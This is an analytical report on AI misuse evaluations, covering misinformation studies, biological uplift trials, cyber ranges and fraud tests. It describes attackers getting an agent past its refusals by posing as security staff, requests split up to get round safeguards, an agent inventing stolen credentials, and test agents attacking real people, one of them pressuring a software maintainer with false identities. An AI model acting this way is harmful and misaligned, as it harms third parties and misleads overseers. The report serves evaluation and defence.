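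The figures also depend on what counts as misinformation. Many of the low ones come from lists of untrustworthy websites, which exclude misleading stories from respectable outlets but include accurate articles from disreputable ones. In the Facebook vaccine data, flagged links made up 0.3% of views and links from low-credibility sites 5.1%, yet the most-viewed link was a mainstream news article in the *Tribune*. A wider definition makes the problem look much larger, but it also makes it harder to decide what a platform should remove, since the *Tribune* headline described a real death.

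Low exposure may also be partly a result of efforts to reduce it. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may have been worse before Facebook and YouTube changed their policies. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2023) links a 4% fall in the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees to a German law that requires large platforms to remove hateful posts within 24 hours. The change is modest, but it suggests that exposure under today's rules is a poor predictor of exposure without them.

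The reassuring results come mostly from the US and western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false and extreme content, particularly where independent news is scarce or few people trust it. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but only 13% of those hours went to countries outside the US. By 2021, it offered its service in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in only 70. These figures are grounds for concern but do not measure harm. The vaccine experiments in ten countries, like those in the UK and the US, measured only people's intentions.

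### Why some exposures changed behaviour

Hannity's viewers heard a similar message night after night from someone they trusted, and it concerned decisions they faced that day, such as whether to cancel a trip. Bursztyn and colleagues add that few people had firm opinions about the virus yet. By contrast, strangers ran the Russian accounts, and most of their audience had already chosen a candidate.

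Repetition alone does not seem to be enough. The covert chatbot in the trial by Velez and colleagues also talked with its users for weeks, but it mentioned basic income only in passing, and they had no decision to make about it. A harmful message does not always need a large audience. A headline has to reach a great many people to change vaccination rates, because those depend on millions of decisions, but an arson attack takes only a few people who are already hostile and have a target nearby.

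For vaccination, using AI to make falsehoods more persuasive would not matter much if few people saw them. Doubling the effect of every flagged link in the Facebook data would raise the estimated loss from 0.05 to 0.10 points per user, still less than a twentieth of the loss from unflagged stories. Large numbers of AI-written posts would also have little effect unless they drew more views. The larger danger would be a well-known politician or broadcaster repeating AI-made claims, or a model giving accurate stories misleading headlines. Budak and colleagues note that false claims often start with politicians and reach far larger audiences through the mainstream media than directly online.

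A model could contribute to violence without reaching a broadcaster's audience. Someone could use it to write hostile messages tailored to a few thousand people who already read such material, without changing the average citizen's feed. A persuasion survey of the general public would include hardly any of those readers, and it would measure their opinions, whereas the danger is that a handful of them might act violently.

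## Biological uplift studies, from question sets to the wet laboratory

Researchers could compare deaths between counties that watched Hannity and counties that watched Carlson because the harm had already happened. There is no such record for AI-assisted biological attacks, so researchers can only make their tests more like the act itself. They have given models written questions, let novices answer similar questions with a model's help, and asked experts to grade written plans. A few have tested novices in a wet laboratory, where people handle cells and DNA. Having a model seems to help most in the written tests and least in the laboratory. But the studies also used different people, models and tasks, so the difference can't be attributed to realism alone.

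### Written questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 beat 94% of virologists, belongs to a type of benchmark described by Zhang and colleagues. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the correct ones. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

The rule also turns modest gains in knowledge into large gains in score. Suppose a question has six statements and someone judges each correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. That person gets the whole question right 0.6⁶ = 4.7% of the time. If help from a model raises the 60% to 76%, the score rises about fourfold, to 19%.

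The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI or help from colleagues. A virologist whose experiment failed would probably ask a colleague first, so the comparison leaves out one of the experts' main resources.

Biology benchmarks were more useful when models did badly on them. As METR points out, a model that scored well below experts was unlikely to be able to give expert help, so companies could use a low score to help rule out danger. A high score doesn't establish danger, because knowing the answers is only part of the work. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed benchmark results with item response theory, which estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers. It found that many tasks were no longer informative. Recent models had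 improved mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk, but that connection is untested.

### Novices answering with a model's help

The study by Zhang and colleagues had two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

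Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also did better than experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But the experts had no models and a short time limit, so this doesn't show that the novices had become better biologists.

The multiplier also doesn't show how often the novices were still wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post whose author worked with AI tools, puts their accuracy at 5% without models and 17% with them. Those rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4, which doesn't quite match the published estimate, but they suggest that novices with models still got most answers wrong. The all-or-nothing marking is probably part of the reason.

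Some features of the study may have made the measured effect too large or too small. Some participants had experience evaluating language models, which most novices lack. For one long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the paper that described the underlying method, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups because the control group didn't have to find it. Of all participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting hazardous information from the models despite the safeguards.

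### Plans that experts grade

Writing a plan is closer to carrying out an attack than answering questions is, because the planner must decide what the steps are. OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind in 2024 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. A RAND trial published the same year also found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model.

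Later models helped more. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's novice trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes a trial in which PhD-level participants with the model did 1.97 times as well on a virus-reconstruction plan as those with only the internet. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes planning trials with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with the model earned 64% of the available marks and those without it earned 37%, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

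That last finding exposes a weakness in using average marks as a proxy. The steps of an experiment depend on one another, so one fatal error is enough to stop the work. If graders award one point for each of ten steps, a plan with nine points may be as useless as a plan with four. A model could therefore raise the average mark a lot without producing any more workable plans. It could also correct the last error in a few good plans, which would barely change the average but matter far more.

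In a small planning trial, one person's score can also dominate the group average, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* illustrates. Reflection, the company that developed Beam, asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. This design measures what releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, not what a model adds to the internet. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. One participant who used Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. The trial's result was not statistically significant.

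Software can replace the graders. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) uses a simulator to test models' plans for assembling DNA. The simulator reports only the first error that would block the work, so it can't show whether the later steps would have succeeded. The paper states that the benchmark doesn't measure whether models improve laboratory results.

### Ten novices at Los Alamos

For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. The task, which takes about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to make a protein related to insulin.

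Three of the five people with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the control group, but the attempts it describes include only two successes.

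Scientists also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the second attempts hard to interpret. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because people without AI could mostly complete it.

Their observations were more informative than the success rates, and revealed two problems that a written benchmark would not detect. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

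### The Active Site trial

From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial at the research nonprofit Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and let them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The tasks used low-risk materials and did not combine to make a dangerous product.

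The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI models and 76 to a group with only the internet. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools for the second group, and nobody in either group could email or message outsiders for advice. Everyone received four hours of training in using models before being assigned to a group. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

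The three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Participants also did a preparatory pipetting task and a measurement task.

| | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
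| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), but that was on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from models. A two-sided test, which could also detect models hindering participants, would roughly double the p-value. Participants with models did succeed at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

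Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant on the same one-sided test. But this comparison leaves out people who gave up or missed too many sessions, so random assignment protects it less against bias.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main outcome before the trial began, which prevented them from choosing a more convenient one later.

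### Why nine completions settle so little

Only four people with models and five without them finished the core sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change such a result. If one more person with models had finished and one fewer without them, the completion rates would have been 6.5% with models and 5.3% without, and the models would have appeared to help.

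The precision of a ratio between two success rates depends mainly on the number of successes, as the usual approximation shows. If *a* of *n* people succeed in one group and *b* of *m* in the other, then:

*standard error of the log ratio ≈ √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)*

For the core sequence, where 4 of 77 participants succeeded in one group and 5 of 76 in the other, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.65. The 95% interval therefore runs from the observed ratio divided by about 3.6 to that ratio multiplied by 3.6. For cell culture, where 53 and 42 people succeeded, the factor is only 1.3. With the same participants and the same weeks of work, the estimate was far more precise for the easier task.

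Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed in the control group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By their planning standards, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would have required about 350 people in each group.

The researchers fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that AI access multiplied success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions are right. The probability of any benefit was 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

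These estimates are more precise than a comparison of nine completions, and they point in the opposite direction. But they depend on treating the five tasks as related, and Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not triple novices' success on a typical task, but it can't distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

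### Progress short of completion

The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. More people with models than without reached every step except the final step of molecular cloning.

That tally is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. An early lead can therefore carry through to most of a task's later steps, which makes the 22 comparisons closer to four pieces of evidence than to 22. A separate analysis for each task, based on how far each person got, put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%.

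The result also depends on which milestone researchers count as success. On the milestones they had set in advance, people with models did better at cell culture (75.3% against 64.5%), cloning (28.6% against 23.7%) and RNA measurement (18.2% against 9.2%). On the milestone for virus production, the two groups were level at about 13%.

Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible, since a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks, but the trial did not follow anyone beyond that point. Some of the progress was also less useful than it seemed. In molecular cloning, people with access to models asked for materials sooner than the control group, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Starting faster adds little if a later step still stops nearly everyone, because an early step has less room for improvement.

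### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One explanation for the poor results is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like or how to avoid contamination. Participants who could use models lost confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while those who could not became more convinced that models would have helped.

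But the pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation well. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half the control group succeeded with only the internet. More than four-fifths of both groups failed at molecular cloning, where people first have to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA to use.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations to see where people had failed at the cloning task. Hong and colleagues had recorded that, of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 56 asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to happen during the lab work.

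The notebooks showed, however, that many people had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used an unsuitable combination and another four used the right combination with the wrong method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice the 21% that the original count implies. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models had often given incorrect advice.

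If all 60 people had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the control group. The 32% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the people who chose a workable plan were probably more capable to begin with. The counts cover only the group with models, so they don't show whether the control group made the same mistakes more or less often.

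Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that learning manual techniques takes days with supervision or weeks without it, learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They believe that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills, and that the need for expert judgement, which takes years to develop, protects society much less than people assume.

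They cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the US in 2022, and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, an engineering biology competition, as evidence that many people can acquire basic skills. But those students generally have teachers and colleagues, whereas about 94% of the unaided novices in the Active Site trial failed to finish the core sequence in eight weeks. The trial supports the claim that some hands-on skills are easier than experts thought, but it provides no direct evidence about the main point of disagreement, which is what skills an attack would require.

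### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions for the core sequence.

| | Internet only | With models |
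|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists gave the least accurate estimates and overestimated what novices could do even without AI. Experts may forget how hard their work is for a beginner, though 17 people are too few to conclude much about virologists.

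The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not have caused the whole change.

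A small change is defensible, even after such a surprising result, because the question covered accidental releases as well as attacks and did not specify who would be responsible. A finding about unaided novices in 2025 provides little evidence about a state programme or a leak from a professional laboratory.

The survey also asked how the forecasters would react to larger effects, which gives a rough conversion from laboratory results to harm. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded, against 5% without them, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%, so a fivefold advantage in the laboratory would slightly more than double the estimate. If half the participants succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%. These figures are judgements, and the forecasters disagreed widely. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from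 0.005% to 1%.

### Whether the trial understates or overstates the danger

The trial may understate the danger because it used older models. Participants began with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks.

Weak prompting is another possible reason, but the evidence for it is mixed. Use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), yet people who used them more were not detectably more successful at cell culture. Asking more questions may not help someone who can't recognise a bad answer. A more practised user might ask different questions. METR points out that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful.

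The researchers also barred participants from studying the tasks at home, consulting a friend or working as a team. A determined group could do all of these things and could work for longer than eight weeks.

Other features made the work easier than a real attempt would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, suitable materials and no reason to hide what they were doing. They did the stages as separate tasks, some of them simplified, and never had to combine them into a complete project.

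Both groups had these advantages, which inflate both success rates but not necessarily the ratio between them. If models help more with finding suppliers or setting up equipment than they did with growing cells, a trial that supplies everything would understate uplift while overstating how many novices could succeed. If the hardest step is buying materials without attracting attention, and models don't help with it, the trial would overstate both uplift and the number of novices who could succeed. Only the group with models could benefit from the absence of safety classifiers, so this may have raised the ratio above what an attacker would gain from an ordinary commercial model.

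The trial's largest gap is that it included no experts. Doubling a novice's 1% chance of success adds only one success per 100 attempts, whereas raising a trained biologist's chance from 20% to 30% adds ten. The total danger also depends on how many people in each group would try.

The planning trials suggest that models help people with doctorates, but they stop before the laboratory work. METR's post calls for pilot trials with experts and explains why these are harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight because the results themselves could be dangerous.

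### Newer models and automated laboratories

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that misled participants in the Active Site trial, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. Both changes should help novices in particular. But the improvement may already have begun to level off in written tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of a model that OpenAI released in November, found it highly capable in biology but found no distinct improvement over earlier models. Since many benchmark questions have become too easy, a flat score could also mean that the tests can no longer detect improvement.

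Better advice may not produce a large effect in the laboratory. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that if Active Site repeated the trial, only 7% of people with models would complete the core sequence in 2026 and 11% in 2030. But they had overestimated the models once and may have overcorrected. They also made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published evidence that bad advice, which newer models can fix, had caused many of the failures.

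Robots could reduce the need for hands-on skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA, and all three runs on the physical robot succeeded. The model did better with the physical robot than in simulation, probably because the researchers showed it each software error until the instructions ran. This is an unusual case of a computer test underestimating laboratory performance. However, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%, and the people running the robot were not novices.

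Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a more ambitious system in Shanghai called AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and coordinate the equipment that runs them. Such a laboratory could let people who lack practical skills run experiments. But skilled staff built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner notes that the work didn't measure how much a novice would gain. An attacker would also need access to such a laboratory, and its operators could refuse the request.

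Only another trial in a wet laboratory can show how much these changes matter. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its study, and Reflection reports that its wet-laboratory trials are at an early stage. The 5.2% success rate comes from participants who used models that are now well over a year old. The 6.6% rate among those without models should stay useful for longer, because it measures what novices can do in eight weeks with an equipped laboratory and the ordinary internet.

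## Cyberattack and fraud tests compared with real targets

A computer attack requires no manual skill, so researchers can let a model carry one out on a practice system instead of asking it for a plan. Such a test covers more of the steps between plan and harm than any biological test, though the practice system may be easier to attack than a real organisation. Researchers can also compare the results with real intrusions.

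### From puzzles to whole networks

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

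Each puzzle tests one skill, while an intruder in a company's network has to chain dozens of steps. AISI therefore builds ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first scouting to full takeover, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

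Models can do well on puzzles long before they finish a range, partly because a range requires many steps in a row. If a model completes each of 32 steps with the same probability, independently of the others, a 90% success rate per step gives it a 3% chance of finishing, 96% gives 27% and 99% gives 72%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, but a small gain in reliability per step can still take a model from usually failing to often finishing.

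A range can also fail to test what its name suggests. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

These ranges had no active defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues conclude in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that tests now probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are, so a model that looks harmless against an excellent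 security team could look dangerous against an average one.

### The early-2025 case against cyber evaluations

Before any model could finish a cyber range, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that many papers wrongly treated a completed task as direct evidence of risk. Risk also depends on how often attackers would use the ability and how much damage they would do with it. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them get past defences, none of which a benchmark score measures directly.

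Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example was phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. Language models could already write convincing emails, but one industry group's count of phishing attacks fell suddenly in 2023 after a provider of free web addresses shut down, and then stayed roughly stable. If losing free addresses affected phishing more than language models did, then the difficulty of writing messages was not what limited it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledged that slow adoption of language models could also explain the figures.

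Lukošiūtė and Swanda then wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot, without revealing the malicious purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to 93% of them, compared with 8% of the blunt requests in an existing benchmark. A safety test made of blunt requests would have greatly overstated how often the model refused to help. Across three models, between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. They still rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up known techniques for people who already had technical skill.

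That rating applied to chat assistants. The same paper warned that automating the later stages of an attack would be more worrying, although setting up agents at the time often took great skill. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reached a related conclusion in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, which called existing cyber evaluations ad hoc and proposed examining the whole attack.

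### The 2025 espionage campaign

Attackers automated those later stages within the year. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

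Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting to attack and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The operators got Claude to take part by posing as employees of legitimate security firms.

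The campaign partly supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda. A well-resourced group had built the software that coordinated the agents, so the ability had not simply passed to novices. Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen login details that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, and a benchmark score would not reflect that extra work.

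But anyone who had used ranges to rule out such a campaign would have been wrong. Before Mythos Preview in April 2026, no publicly released model had finished the range The Last Ones, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A model had to work alone against one fixed target on that range, while the spies could step in at difficult moments and try many organisations. If an attack has a 10% chance of success against each of 30 independent targets, the chance of at least one success is 96%. Even if a model failed all ten runs on a range, its true success rate could be as high as 26%.

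Anthropic could observe only the attackers' use of Claude. Its report confirms that they entered networks and extracted data, but it does not name the victims or estimate the damage. Anthropic also noticed the sustained activity and banned the accounts, a defence that ranges leave out. Attackers can avoid that defence by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers. AISI found that the most capable open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

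### AISI's hardest network

AISI built Zero Energy to address the limitations of its ranges. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Each model had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's models did so in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median times and costs, and Thesis9 gives the run counts.

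| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Both successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

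The attack succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the true success rate on this network at 78% or higher with 95% confidence. This estimate doesn't extend to other networks, because every run had the same target. The simulated company was also small and had no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

A setup error made the task easier than AISI intended. The models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones, although they still had no login details. The result therefore mainly shows what the models can do after they gain a foothold. If they could gain one in only one company in five, they would succeed against at most 20% of companies, even if they never failed afterwards.

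Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no person or AI responding to alerts. The lack of responders matters more for slower attacks. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping an intruder each hour, a 15.4-hour attack would escape them 45% of the time and a 42.6-hour attack 11% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both have perfect scores on the range, but the faster model would succeed about four times as often against these defenders. In practice, however, a faster attack might set off more alarms.

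Real organisations sometimes have weak monitoring. When AISI let models search for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems, a basic commercial alerting product did not flag any of the models' activity. A test range without defenders may therefore resemble a poorly monitored company fairly well.

AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since larger budgets or human guidance could improve performance. That is reasonable for what the models can do, but the result does not set a minimum success rate for real attacks, because AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use and a live target might have defenders.

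Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* was more cautious. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but could not compromise fully hardened ones. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, so the two organisations may mean different things by the word. The extra starting access could be another reason for the difference in results. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in two categories where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%, so those categories could not measure any further improvement. Scores for evading detection barely differed, at 52% and 51%.

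Ranges also go out of date quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The Zero Energy range took five months to build. At that pace, the length of the tasks the best models could complete would have more than doubled in that time.

### Live targets in 2026

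Some attacks on live targets in 2026 came from the tests themselves. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a July evaluation in which AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the 122 runs, including nine of these ten.

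In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several attempts came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on human vigilance.

Nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders, so this was not misuse as defined here. It is still useful evidence about laboratory proxies for real harm, because the same models interacted with both a simulated network and real people. The attempts failed partly because someone reviewed the code, a safeguard that a simulated network without users lacks. But a criminal could deliberately direct a model at many such projects and succeed if just one reviewer was careless.

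Other developers had similar incidents. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to several in which models attacked real targets after being told only to complete a cyber evaluation. One involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not responsible for that attack.

### Which came first, the test or the attack

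The answer depends on the test.

| Date | Test result | Action against real targets |
|---|---|---|
| From April 2025 | Models begin to complete expert-level puzzles | |
| September 2025 | | Anthropic detects the espionage campaign |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview finishes a weakly defended range | |
| July 2026 | | Agents in an AISI test target real people |
| December 2026 | AISI reports that two models compromised Zero Energy in every completed run | |

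AI models solved expert puzzles about five months before the espionage campaign and first completed a range about seven months after it. The puzzles therefore gave early warning even though they omitted most of an attack, while success on the more realistic ranges came too late to do so. One campaign is not enough to establish a usual delay. Such attacks may also have begun before this campaign was detected, so real use may have preceded success on the ranges by longer than the table suggests.

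Completing a cyber range is stronger evidence of danger than a high score on biology questions, because it covers the second and third links of the chain and part of the fourth. A model attacking a range uses much the same software and commands as it would against a company, gets feedback within minutes on whether a step worked, and can repeat an attempt for a few hundred dollars. A written virology test leaves out the laboratory work that stopped most novices in the Active Site trial.

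Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying in July, before Zero Energy, that the field is still "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a UK government case study, also says that synthetic environments give a limited understanding. Both criticisms matter most when predicting how an attack would affect a defended organisation. A model's failure on a range is still not reassuring, because an attacker can add human help and look for a weaker target.

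### Romance scams, false executives and stolen identities

Fraud is also digital, but its success depends on how another person responds. In *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues examined how much practical help a criminal could get from a text model. With advice from law enforcement experts, they wrote series of requests for romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. Some series stated the criminal purpose, and others split the work into requests that looked harmless. The imagined criminals ranged from people without technical skills to organised groups.

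AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* summarises more than 20,000 evaluations of 14 models. The researchers scored each response on whether a criminal could use it directly and on whether it gave better information than a basic web search. They scored 88.5% of responses low on the first measure and 67.5% low on the second. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight.

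Those few responses came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. Larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful to criminals. Splitting up a request worked better than stating its purpose. The low scores therefore partly reflect models refusing to help rather than being unable to. The scores are also averages across models, but a criminal can choose the most helpful one. A test meant to estimate how much help criminals could get should give most weight to the best freely available model.

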